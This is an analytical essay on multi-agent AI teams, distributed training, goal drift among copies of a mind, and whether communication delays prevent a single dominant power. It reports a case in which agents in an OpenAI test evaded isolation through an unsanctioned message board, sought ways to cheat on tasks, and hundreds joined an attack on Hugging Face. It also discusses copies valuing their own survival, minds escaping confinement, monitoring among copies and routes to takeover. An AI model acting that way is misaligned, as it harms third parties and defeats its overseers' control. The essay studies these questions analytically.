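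The Moon task used small models that were already old when the paper came out, so newer ones may do better. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test this. They found that compromise protects a team against sabotage, since a member that deliberately made terrible suggestions did little damage.

### Larger teams and teams that train together

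Several studies find that performance rises and then falls as a team of agents grows, much as the Universal Scalability Law predicts for speed. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on algebra questions rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. The paper attributes the fall to coordination overhead, because accuracy still fell when the researchers held constant the length of the text each agent read. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 51 questions, in which case the fall from four agents to eight would be a difference of four questions. The models also date from 2024.

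The ability of the individual agents matters too. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested designs with one to seven agents on computer-administration tasks. Adding agents helped only if the underlying model was good enough, and designs of moderate complexity did best.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents that had to exchange information to find an answer. Teams of 50 or 100 need a hierarchy, or at least a way to choose whom to talk to, and the study concludes that coordination on this scale is "largely beyond the reach of current LLMs". It ran each set-up only once, so the details may partly reflect chance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that fixing which agents talk to each other can limit the added overhead as teams grow.

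AI companies have had some success using teams of agents for broad searches. According to Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, a group of agents answered 86.57% of a set of questions that require extensive web searches, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. The gain is small, and some of it may come from extra computing.

The models in these studies had mostly learned to work alone. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in a group. A "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model, and the agents coordinate through a message board and shared files. Training rewarded every agent for the group's result and set a time limit, which made working in parallel worthwhile.

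The researchers compared the eight-specialist group with a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the group before it could submit an answer. Over 12 sets of tasks, the two had similar average scores, but the group took about a third of the time. On a hard mathematics problem, for example, the group took 48 minutes and the single agent took 132. Eight agents that worked separately, with a final step to choose the best answer, also scored about the same but took nearly twice as long as the group. The times are reconstructions that assume a fixed speed for every model, which removes the effect of busy servers.

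The group's advantage was therefore mostly speed. It scored better on 12 of 16 tests than a single agent that could stop at any time, but letting the single agent think longer recovered about four-fifths of that gain. Adding specialists sometimes lowered scores, even after training. On the hard mathematics problems, scores rose from 24% with no specialists to 45% with up to four, then fell to 39% with up to eight. On one set of difficult programming tasks, two specialists improved the score but eight lowered it.

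As training went on, the groups developed hierarchies without being told to. The share of specialists hired as lead engineers on software projects rose from about 1% to 11%. The leads spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists, because they built the core of the product and the others followed their work. This somewhat supports the view that a hierarchy can reduce communication, though the groups never had more than nine members.

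Much larger groups already exist. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that thousands of agents can contribute to a mathematical project, but a single result can't establish how much faster they were than a hundred would have been.

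### Training one model on many machines

Training is a closer analogy to one mind spread over many machines, because all the machines are improving a single model. A model learns through a long series of small updates to its weights. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must run serially. Within an update, machines can work on different examples in parallel and then average the changes they compute.

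Adding machines therefore lets each update use more examples, which resembles Gustafson's growing task. But beyond a certain number of examples per update, the model learns very little from extra ones, and the builder needs more updates instead. Each update also takes a minimum time, because the calculation has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, with chips exchanging results along the way.

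Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated this limit for a three-month training run in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). Under their baseline assumptions, moving data between chips would begin to waste a large part of the hardware's capacity at about 10^28 calculations, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. A run of more than about 10^31 calculations would be impossible even at low efficiency. They noted that these limits would rise a great deal if developers could use more examples per update or build models with fewer, wider layers.

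Most of the delays in the estimate arise between chips in the same building, so the size of the Earth has little effect on it. Distance does matter when data centres far apart have to exchange a lot of data. Suppose each update takes five seconds to compute and two data centres on opposite sides of the planet have to combine their results. A round trip of 200 milliseconds adds just 4%, but sending the data takes much longer. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the sites synchronised after every update, they would spend most of their time waiting.

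They could wait far less by synchronising rarely. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of updates. The groups then combine their changes, and all continue from the result. In the paper's experiments, eight groups produced as good a model as fully synchronised training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, synchronising after every 500 updates would add about 16 seconds to 42 minutes of computing, or less than 1%.

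The first experiments used small models, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) sends the weights in portions while training continues, so the machines don't have to stop to exchange them all at once. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that with careful tuning the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. It also works well with more examples per update, which is directly relevant to the 2024 estimate because such runs need fewer updates in sequence.

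These results favour the view that distance matters little. Copies on different continents can learn as parts of one model even though their weights match exactly only about once every 40 minutes. But training tolerates infrequent synchronisation unusually well, because a useful change that arrives late is still useful and the copies can average their changes. Plans can't always be combined this way, since the average of two good plans may be a bad one. Infrequent synchronisation lets more machines take part, but the updates must still happen in sequence, and each still takes a minimum time.

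### Limits of computation or poor teamwork

Language-model teams clearly perform disappointingly partly because of how they work together. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave the same jobs to preassigned and self-organised teams, so Amdahl's limit was the same for both. Yet one kind of team was typically faster than a single agent, and the other was slower. The teams on the Moon task had access to the expert's answer but moved away from it. Neither failure follows from any theorem about distributed systems.

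Training can correct some of this. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained for group work did better in a group of eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 tests. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia developed from the same base model without that training, did worse in a group on 12 of the 16. Zarov and colleagues caution that Nemotron may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation. Either way, different training changed the result, so the original weakness can't have been a limit of computation.

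Communication overhead is probably also higher for these teams than it would be for a single large mind. Agents have to put what they know into words, which loses information, as Kim and colleagues point out. Machines that train a model together exchange its weights directly, and the parts of a mind might likewise exchange their internal states. This would lower β, but messages would still take time to arrive and be processed.

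Dependencies are harder to remove through engineering. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured smaller speed-ups when more of the work was dependent, and teams working on serial jobs had almost reached the limit. Even in the trained groups, 26% to 50% of the tokens lay on the critical path for nearly all the sets of tasks. If all nine agents were busy whenever the work allowed it, Amdahl's law turns those figures into a p of roughly 0.56 to 0.83. Even an unlimited number of agents could then do the same work at most 2.3 to 6 times as fast as one.

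That range is inferred from one model's behavior, and it counts every badly divided task as truly serial. A better organiser would find more to do in parallel, so the real ceiling for such work is probably higher. The range also applies to tasks of a fixed size, but a mind with more machines could attempt more tasks or harder ones.

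## Whether separated copies with the same goals remain one agent

The parts of a hierarchy lack shared state much of the time, so people who still regard the whole as one agent usually point to shared goals. If every part has the same goals, each can often do what the others would have chosen without asking them.

### Acting on different information

Economists have a theory of this situation. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), studied groups whose members all want the same result but know different things. Before anything happens, the members agree on a rule for each of them, which assigns an action to every observation that member might make. If member i observes yᵢ, its action is aᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ). The team chooses the rules that maximise the expected value of

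u(a₁, a₂, ..., x)

where x is the state of the world and u is the payoff, which is the same for everyone. An outsider can't bribe one member to act against the team, because whatever is bad for the team is equally bad for that member.

Without communication, the team loses the value of the missing information, which is its best expected payoff when everyone knows everything minus its best expected payoff when each member knows only its own observation.

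For example, suppose copies of one mind run in Dublin and Singapore, and both receive a request for the same analysis, worth 10 units. Either site can do it. A site that does the work loses 1 unit if it has idle machines and 9 if it is busy and has to interrupt something else. Each site is busy half the time, independently of the other, and knows only its own situation. A second analysis adds no value. Before they separated, the copies agreed that each would do the analysis if its site was idle.

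| Dublin | Singapore | Payoff with full information | Payoff under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | 9 | 8 |
| Idle | Busy | 9 | 9 |
| Busy | Idle | 9 | 9 |
| Busy | Busy | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 7 | 6.5 |

The rule fails when both sites are idle and duplicate the work, and when both are busy and neither does it. Together these errors lose an average of 0.5 units, which is the value of the missing information. If the copies ignored even their local information, they could do no better than always giving the job to the same site, for an average of 5.

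A message between the two cities takes at least 56 milliseconds. If the analysis loses one unit of value for every 100 milliseconds of delay, waiting for the other site's news loses 0.56 units, slightly more than the news is worth, so the copies do better by following the rule at once. They don't need the common knowledge that the two generals lacked, because they settled the rule before they separated.

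The result changes if their actions interfere with each other. Suppose the job is instead to send a command correcting a satellite's course, and two commands would push it too far and leave it no better off. When both sites are idle, the rule now loses 2 units, and its average falls to 4. Letting Dublin send every command and ignoring what Singapore knows would be better, with an average of 5. With full information, the average would still be 7, so the missing information is now worth 2 units, four times as much as before. Shared goals are therefore a good substitute for shared state when the parts can act independently, but a much poorer one when the right action for one part depends on what another is doing at the same moment.

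Team theory also assumes that the members can find the best rules in advance. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can always find them for two agents that act over many steps and see different things. The rules also cover only events that someone foresaw. In an unforeseen situation, a copy could predict what another copy will do by asking what it would do in the other's place, which should work better for copies than for strangers. But thinking alike can also cause clashes, as when three agents running on the same Gemini model all claimed the same programming job.

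### Why copies might coordinate cheaply

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a world in which people can run software models of human brains and copy them freely. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulation's owner could save it at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity on these tasks severalfold, but only if the emulations were willing to be replaced.

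The same method could produce workers with reliable motives. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same loyalties, so a superorganism could test some of them exhaustively, even in staged situations, and then rely on the rest.

Whether an emulation would accept deletion depends partly on what it counts as survival. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. This is indirect evidence, because the survey asked about a person's future self, not about other copies of the same original. Shulman adds that even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them care about one another. If A creates B and C and values them equally, A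 will want each of them to value the other as much as itself.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own interests, keep information to themselves and need monitoring. If every worker were an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, that wanted what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control a whole economy. But the argument covers only the costs that come from differences in values, and workers who share all of the chief executive's aims can still be following an outdated plan.

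Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a firm run by copies of its chief executive, with a central version that keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. Patel expects almost no miscommunication because the copies would exchange internal representations directly instead of using words. He is only "25% sure" that such firms will work roughly like this. In a footnote he adds that they may prefer compressed messages, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

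Sending a large amount of data takes time, which Patel overlooks in expecting ideas to spread through such a firm instantly. In the earlier training example, sending 100 billion weights takes 16 seconds, which would feel like about six months to a mind running at a million times human speed. Most updates would be much smaller than a complete copy, but a fast firm would still have to choose what to share.

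*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats large collectives of AIs as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the extreme case, all the members are copies of a single agent. A collective could coordinate through something like a market, or a centre could direct it, since an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. The paper leaves open whether identical models would gain much from working together, because human groups benefit from having different specialists. It also leaves open how to protect such groups from corrupted members and from bad ideas that spread by persuasion.

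*AGIs as collectives* suggests that thinking of a group of cooperating agents as one AGI might be useful, because together they can do more than any one of them. The essay compares them to humanity, which overtook chimpanzees through the combined efforts of millions of people. This is a reasonable way to think about a group's capability, but it shows little about whether the group is one agent, since those millions of people often fought one another.

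### A large group without a central planner

A case from July 2026 shows that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

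OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, so it gave them no central planner and no way to talk to each other. They developed leaders anyway. One agent became a key coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, a mild form of the self-sacrifice Shulman describes.

Not all of the other 500 agents refused to take part. They had joined the board at different times, and the vast majority of agents using it at the height of the attack participated. At least one agent declined because it judged the effort malicious, so being in the same situation did not guarantee the same decision.

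The case is better evidence about cooperation than about unity, because the agents in OpenAI's tests came from several different models and were not all copies of one mind. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and each could benefit from a general way to cheat. Similar interests were enough to sustain a joint project for a few days, but the case doesn't show whether the agents would have kept cooperating once those interests diverged.

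### How copies come to want different things

The economist Robin Hanson (not the Keith Henson of the earlier calculations) replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small, static file that every part can easily share. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate a large mind's values so neatly from the rest of it. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills. For instance, a copy that spends years negotiating contracts might start to care about winning for its own sake.

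Hanson also notes that natural and human systems share values closely only on small scales. The parts of one brain are more aligned in their values than the members of a family, and a firm's employees are more aligned than a nation's citizens. Because the members of a family or nation don't start out identical, this is only suggestive evidence about minds that do.

Copies can have different goals from the start if a goal refers to the agent that has it. When a mind that wants to keep itself running makes a copy, each wants to keep *itself* running. If there is only enough hardware for one, they become rivals even though their code is identical. The copies share a goal only if it concerns something outside them, such as whether a disease dies out. Even then, a copy might later come to value its own survival, because continuing to run helps with almost any task.

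Copies that can modify themselves might also diverge if one accidentally changes its goals while trying to improve its skills. An attacker or a hardware fault might corrupt a copy's goals too.

### How far copies drift between synchronisations

Cannell expects delay to split accelerated minds as it once split human cultures. But delay does little harm if the parts hardly change while it lasts. What matters is how far they drift between one synchronisation and the next. In a simple model, two copies start with the same goals, and the gap between them then grows steadily:

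gap = g × k × T

Here g is how much the gap grows per subjective year, k is the speed-up factor, and T is the number of clock years between synchronisations. If the copies stop cooperating once the gap reaches some limit D, they must synchronise at least once every D/(gk) clock years.

Nobody knows what g would be for a large artificial mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap grows by 1% of D per subjective year. Then the copies could safely spend 100 subjective years apart. The last column shows the greatest distance at which they could exchange a question and an answer within that time.

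| Speed-up factor | Longest safe interval | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 50 light-years |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 18 light-days |
| 1 million | 53 minutes | 26 light-minutes, about three times the distance to the Sun |
| 1 billion | 3.2 seconds | 1.6 light-seconds, somewhat beyond the Moon |

On these assumptions, signal delay would not stop even a mind running a billion times faster than a human from keeping its copies aligned anywhere on Earth. Limited bandwidth might stop it, because the copies would have to synchronise every 3.2 seconds, too little time to send all those weights. Faster drift would shorten all the intervals in proportion. If g were 100 times higher, copies running at a million times human speed would have to synchronise about every 32 seconds.

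The model assumes that the copies drift steadily in different directions. If the drift is random, the typical gap grows only with the square root of time, so quadrupling the time only doubles the gap. Specialised work is more likely to cause steady drift, because a copy that does the same job every day keeps responding to the same local pressures.

### Fixed goals

One way to reduce g is to store the goals separately from the rest of the mind and block any change to them. This might work if Hanson is wrong and values can be separated from other knowledge. But any mistake in the original goals would then become permanent in every copy.

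Copies that keep the same goals can still work against each other if they have different evidence. Suppose two copies both want to protect the public. One tries to shut down a power station because it has detected a fault there, while the other knows only that hospitals need the electricity and tries to keep the station running. They could settle the dispute as soon as they exchanged their evidence, though an observer might think their goals had diverged.

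A designer could also use Shulman's tests to select copies for loyalty. Hanson replies that genetic and cultural evolution have already made people well suited to loyal teams, so he expects further gains in loyalty to reduce other traits, such as mental agility.

### Resetting and merging

Shulman proposes to correct drift by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. This removes any change in the copy's values, but also everything it has learned. If a copy needs eight hours to learn a job and the superorganism replaces it after 40, it spends a fifth of that time learning. Shulman suggests saving a new version after the training, so that later copies start with the knowledge they need. But that version would also contain any change in values from the training, so the superorganism would have to test it again.

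Merging the copies would preserve what they learn. Patel expects a central mind to absorb its copies' experience through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. The training method DiLoCo provides some evidence that this can work, though the copies it combines are all learning the same task. Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to merge minds that have adapted to different jobs. A single version that did best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist in that job.

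Merging can also reduce drift. If n copies drift randomly and independently, the average of their goals typically drifts only 1/√n as far as one copy's, so averaging 100 copies cuts the drift to a tenth. Averaging doesn't help if all the copies drift in the same direction, for example because they all accept the same bad argument. Their goals would then still match each other but differ from those of the mind they came from.

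### Mutual checking

Copies could also monitor each other. For two superorganisms that distrust each other, Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with members from both. Each member could raise an alarm independently. All messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide a code in them. The superorganisms would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so they couldn't pass on what they learned about the places they inspected.

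Shulman suggests that a superorganism could provide one monitor for every other resident, which would make half the population full-time monitors. Random checks would require fewer monitors but take longer to find corrupted copies. If inspectors checked a random 1% of copies each day, a corrupted copy would remain undetected for 100 days on average, or about 270 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed.

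Copies that inspect one another may also share the same blind spots. If enough of them send false messages, the group may be unable to agree on which ones are corrupt. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that, without unforgeable signatures on messages, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

Distance makes a group of copies harder to hold together, whether by control or by cooperation. If a centre controls the copies, its orders and inspections may arrive after the copies have changed. Copies that cooperate as equals have to rely on old reports about one another. Under either arrangement, a group could therefore fragment if it grows too large for the speed at which it operates.

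Hanson thinks that emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation without shared values, through property rights, contracts and trade. They would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other emulations, and he expects applying these rights among copies of the same emulation would cost little more. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers a whole civilisation. If he is right, copies whose goals had drifted apart could still work together. But they would no longer be a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, because an outsider could offer some of them a deal at the expense of the rest.

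## What the limits imply for one dominant power or many

Hanson's doubt that one organisation could span a whole civilisation also applies to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If delay or drifting goals prevent such an organisation, the future will be multipolar, however capable individual minds become.

### What a singleton has to do

Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Neither power requires a single stream of thought. For example, a government collects taxes through thousands of offices without consulting the head of state about individual tax bills.

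Some of his examples are even less like a single mind. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count the cultures and their values as a singleton. A moral code could also produce one if it required its followers to favour one another and enough people joined, because outsiders would then have a reason to join too. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and the people living under it would hardly notice it.

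Bostrom's broad use of "agency" makes the singleton easier to defend against arguments based on communication delay. Shared values could keep a world unified without any messages, but they would not give anyone the power to change its direction. Most people who hope for or fear a singleton imagine one that can make new decisions and impose them everywhere. That kind of singleton needs to communicate, though perhaps not quickly.

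### Whether control requires conversation

Cannell thinks strong singletons would be unlikely or impossible among minds sped up a billion times, and that even global governments and modern markets would probably fail. At that speed, a reply from the far side of the Earth takes about six subjective years. His conclusion follows only if an agency can't control a mind that thinks for years between messages.

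This premise is too strong for most kinds of control. A prison governor controls inmates with walls and guards, without following their thoughts. An agency that owned the power stations and chip factories could limit what a fast mind did, however much it thought between inspections. Markets also worked when news travelled by ship, although prices in distant cities could differ for months.

The premise is more plausible when thought alone can create a threat. In six subjective years, a mind might find a flaw in the software that confines it and escape before the centre learned of the attempt. A local guard running at the same speed might stop it, but the centre would then depend on the guard's loyalty.

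A singleton could also avoid the problem by forbidding minds to run at extreme speeds. Henson expects minds to speed up because they compete for status and advantage, but an established singleton would have no equal to compete with. Cannell's argument is therefore stronger against a singleton that tries to form among minds that are already very fast.

### Two routes to dominance

Takahashi leaves the possibility of a singleton open and asks which constraints an agent would have to overcome to become one. He distinguishes four futures:

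- In the singleton scenario, one agent gains a decisive advantage over all others.
- In the multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors stop agents short of dominance, though one might still achieve it later.
- In the ecosystem scenario, agents reach a limit before any can dominate. Many interdependent agents remain, and people rely on them too heavily to shut them down.
- In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

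An agent could become dominant through what Takahashi calls an outward intelligence explosion, taking control of most of the world's computing power. It would then be large and scattered, so the locality constraint would limit how much of that power it could use before a deadline. It would also need to predict its rivals' behaviour further ahead than their reaction time and the message delay between them, and to foresee disturbances from the environment. Takahashi considers these conditions stringent.

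In an inward intelligence explosion, the agent multiplies its initial lead by improving its own hardware. It might stay compact, so distance would matter much less. Its progress would depend on physical experiments, which take as long as the processes they study. Takahashi notes that simulating new materials in enough detail generally takes longer than the real process. The agent could also improve its design more easily if its mind were nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, because it could then work on one module at a time. Nobody has shown that a mind at or above human level can be designed this way.

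Luck might also help an agent dominate. If chance gave one agent a nearly decisive lead, that agent might make the lead permanent before the others caught up. Whether it had enough time would depend partly on the speed of takeoff.

Takahashi sets a higher standard for dominance than Bostrom. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent, whereas Bostrom requires only enough advantage for complete world domination. An agent might therefore become a singleton in Bostrom's sense without meeting Takahashi's standard, just as a state that can't prevent every burglary may still be able to defeat every army.

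### What extra computing power buys

A simple formula shows what Takahashi's logarithmic gain from extra computing power would mean. Suppose that looking n moves ahead takes bⁿ operations, where b is the number of possibilities at each move. An agent that can perform C operations can then look ahead

n = log C / log b

moves. If b is 10, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power sees only three moves further.

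Takahashi expects logarithmic gains from added computing power both on problems whose computing needs grow polynomially with size and on those whose needs grow exponentially, but only the exponential ones behave this way. If the computation needed grows with the cube of a problem's size, a thousand times the computing power handles a problem ten times as large. How much more computing power improves an agent's foresight therefore depends on what it is predicting. Weather supports Takahashi's view, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Forecasters have gained only about one day of useful range per decade, even with far faster computers and better observations.

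A small gain in foresight can still decide a contest. Chess programs' ratings have grown only logarithmically with speed, typically by very roughly 60 points per doubling, so a program a thousand times faster would gain about 600 points. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that lead has an expected score of 97%, counting draws as half a win.

Even 97% might not be enough for a singleton, which has to survive every serious challenge. If each of 100 challenges carried a 3% risk of fatal defeat, its chance of surviving them all would be about 5%. Takahashi is therefore right that an agent relying on prediction needs an overwhelming lead. But he emphasises prediction only for agents whose mass and energy are of the same order of magnitude. An agent that owned nearly all the factories and power stations would need less foresight, because it could make some mistakes and still win.

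### How long contests last

Whether delay matters in a contest depends on how long the contest takes. The table gives rough durations for several kinds of contest and the number of 0.2-second round trips to the far side of the Earth that fit into each.

| Contest | Duration | Round trips that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Race between trading algorithms | 5 microseconds | 0 |
| Very fast cyber attack | 1 second | 5 |
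| Longer cyber operation | 1 hour | 18,000 |
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 9,000 |
| Construction of a chip factory | 2 years | about 300 million |

These numbers stay the same for the missile and the factory however fast the minds think. To a mind running at a million times human speed, the missile's flight would seem to last 57 years and each reply 2.3 days. Faster thought stretches both times in the same proportion, so the mind could still exchange 9,000 messages with its most distant part before the missile landed.

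The numbers do change when the speed of thinking is the limiting factor. Suppose two programs search each other's software for flaws, and the search takes an hour at human speed. At a million times human speed, it would take 3.6 milliseconds, too little time for a distant centre to contribute.

The speed of a cyber attack often depends on things slower than thought. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That was too fast for human administrators, but each doubling took as long as about 40 network round trips. Network capacity limited the worm's spread, and it would have limited a cleverer worm too.

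### A nearby rival against a distant centre

Suppose a rival starts a contest that will last for time T, and the centre needs time D to receive the news and send back an order. The rival can think for the whole of T, but the centre can think only for T − D. If the centre has k times the rival's computing power and the work divides well among its machines, it can do more computing than the rival when

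k > T / (T − D)

With D at 0.2 seconds, the centre needs only 2% more computing power than its rival for a ten-second contest. It needs 25% more for a one-second contest and five times the rival's power for a quarter-second contest. If the contest lasts 0.2 seconds or less, no lead is large enough, and only agents already on the spot can respond.

The centre can close this gap by stationing agents everywhere in advance, but doing so divides its forces. Suppose it owns 99% of the world's computing power, spread evenly over 100 sites, and a rival has the remaining 1% in one place. The centre has 99 times the rival's power worldwide, but only about the same amount at the site under attack. Nearby sites can help, because a signal takes only 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back. If ten other sites are within that distance, the centre has about eleven times the rival's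 power almost at once.

Local agents therefore remove most of the speed disadvantage, but an agent strong enough to defeat a rival may also be strong enough to rebel. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to prevent internal threats as well as external ones.

A dominant power's rivals face the same communication delays it does. A compact rival has an advantage in short contests close to home, but it has to spread out to take over the planet, and it then meets the dominant power's local agents wherever it goes. Several scattered rivals would be worse off, because they would have to coordinate over the same distances and also settle their differences. In very short contests, delay mostly helps whoever is already there, whether that is a singleton trying to stay in power or several established powers resisting an agent that is trying to become a singleton.

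For a singleton on Earth, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than signal delay. Building a rival from scratch usually takes long enough for a watchful singleton to intervene, since a chip factory takes years to build. Stealing computers is quicker, because a program as big as the 200-gigabyte model in the training example could copy itself in 16 seconds. That is enough time for 80 round-trip signals, but they help only if the centre notices the theft. Bostrom suggests that wider use of cryptography could make centralised singletons harder to form.

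### An empire governed by letter

Spain ruled the Philippines from 1565 to 1898, for most of that time through Mexico. Ships crossed the Pacific only about once a year, and an exchange of letters between Madrid and Manila commonly took two years or more. The crown therefore gave its governors wide discretion under standing laws. A court in Manila could check the governor, and a judge reviewed his conduct when his term ended. Officials in the Spanish Empire could also use the formula "I obey but do not comply" to suspend an order that didn't suit local conditions while they appealed to the king.

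This arrangement was vulnerable to sudden attack. In 1762 a British fleet from India reached Manila before the city had official word of war with Britain, and captured it within two weeks. News of the capture reached Europe only after Britain and Spain had signed a peace treaty. The treaty required the return of any conquests it didn't mention, and the British left in 1764. Spain lost Manila to a nearby rival because its government was too far away to help, but Spain then kept the colony for another 134 years.

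The case shows that a government can control distant territory for centuries with very slow messages. It is weaker evidence about a singleton, because Spain always had powerful rivals and never prevented all threats to its supremacy. Spain's officials were also humans who shared a religion and legal tradition with Madrid, and the colony relied on silver from Mexico. A two-year exchange is also short compared with the six subjective years in Cannell's billion-fold case.

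Faster communication also favours a singleton on Earth. Spain's letters travelled no faster than enemy fleets, so an attack could arrive before the warning. Today a message crosses the planet in about a tenth of a second and a missile takes half an hour, so the centre can learn of a physical attack long before it lands. A digital attack can travel as fast as the warning, so it could still arrive first, as the British fleet could.

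### Other planets and other stars

Beyond the Earth, delays grow much longer:

| Distance from the Earth | Round trip at the speed of light |
|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Neptune | about 8 hours |
| The nearest star after the Sun | 8.5 years |
| The far edge of the Milky Way | about 150,000 years |

Within the solar system, a message still travels far faster than a fleet, since today's spacecraft take months to reach Mars. A government could therefore hold Mars much as governments once held distant continents, provided it left more decisions to local agents. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes how ancient Israelite communities depended on runners for laws, warnings and the dates of rituals. Jewish communities too far from Jerusalem to learn in time when the month had begun followed an agreed rule instead, celebrating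 festivals for two days rather than one.

Existing law gives states some authority in space but not the effective control that a singleton needs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there but lets them keep jurisdiction over the people and objects they launch, and it requires "continuing supervision" of private missions (Haqq-Misra 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). Haqq-Misra thinks this supervision may be impractical even for a settlement on Mars, and that inspectors may be unable to visit equipment near another star. Bostrom writes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton would therefore have to stop colonies from forming or keep control of them all.

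Between stars, an attack may arrive soon after the warning. If a fleet travels a distance L at speed v, and news of its departure travels at the speed of light, c, the target has a warning time of

L/v − L/c

A fleet from the nearest star would give 4.2 years' warning at half the speed of light, but only about 16 days at 99% of the speed of light. Fast ships also make escape easier. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, expect that competing groups would either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand rapidly to claim as many resources as possible. A pursuer that leaves later at the same speed never catches up with a group that keeps going.

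Live Science's *Aliens Apart* proposes a "one percent rule" that limits an empire to the distance people can travel in about 1% of a lifetime. Roman troops could reach the most distant provinces within that time, in months or less, and steamships and railways later let Britain control a larger area. For a 100-year human lifespan, the rule allows about one year of travel, which is too little to reach another star even near the speed of light. But a machine that lasted a million years could travel 10,000 light-years under the same rule. Two empires are weak evidence for the rule, and the calculation mainly shows how much the limit depends on lifespan.

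Sending the government with the settlers is a more promising way to hold star systems together. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. The essay also describes small probes that carry an AGI and tiny robots to other stars, where they build an industrial base and radio telescopes to receive further instructions. By its estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The dominant power might then fill those systems with its own agents before anyone else arrived.

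These agents would share goals but would go years at a time without sharing current information. *far coordination*, a set of rough notes, suggests that they could coordinate without messages, because the same computation gives the same answer everywhere. For example, two colonies could use the same method to divide the uninhabited stars between them. But they would reach the same division only if they started from the same data, and distant colonies would often have different data.

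If a colony defects, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Forethought thinks that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, several owners could keep their original shares indefinitely, and the galaxy would remain multipolar. A singleton could also exist under these conditions, but it would have to keep its agents loyal because it couldn't rely on reconquering a disloyal colony.

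Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, by contrast expects attackers to win in the end, though he admits most people he has spoken to disagree. His argument is statistical. Suppose there are 100 million independent star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of releasing something that could destroy the whole civilisation, such as hostile self-copying machines. The chance that at least one does so is then about 10% per century and more than 99% over 5,000 years.

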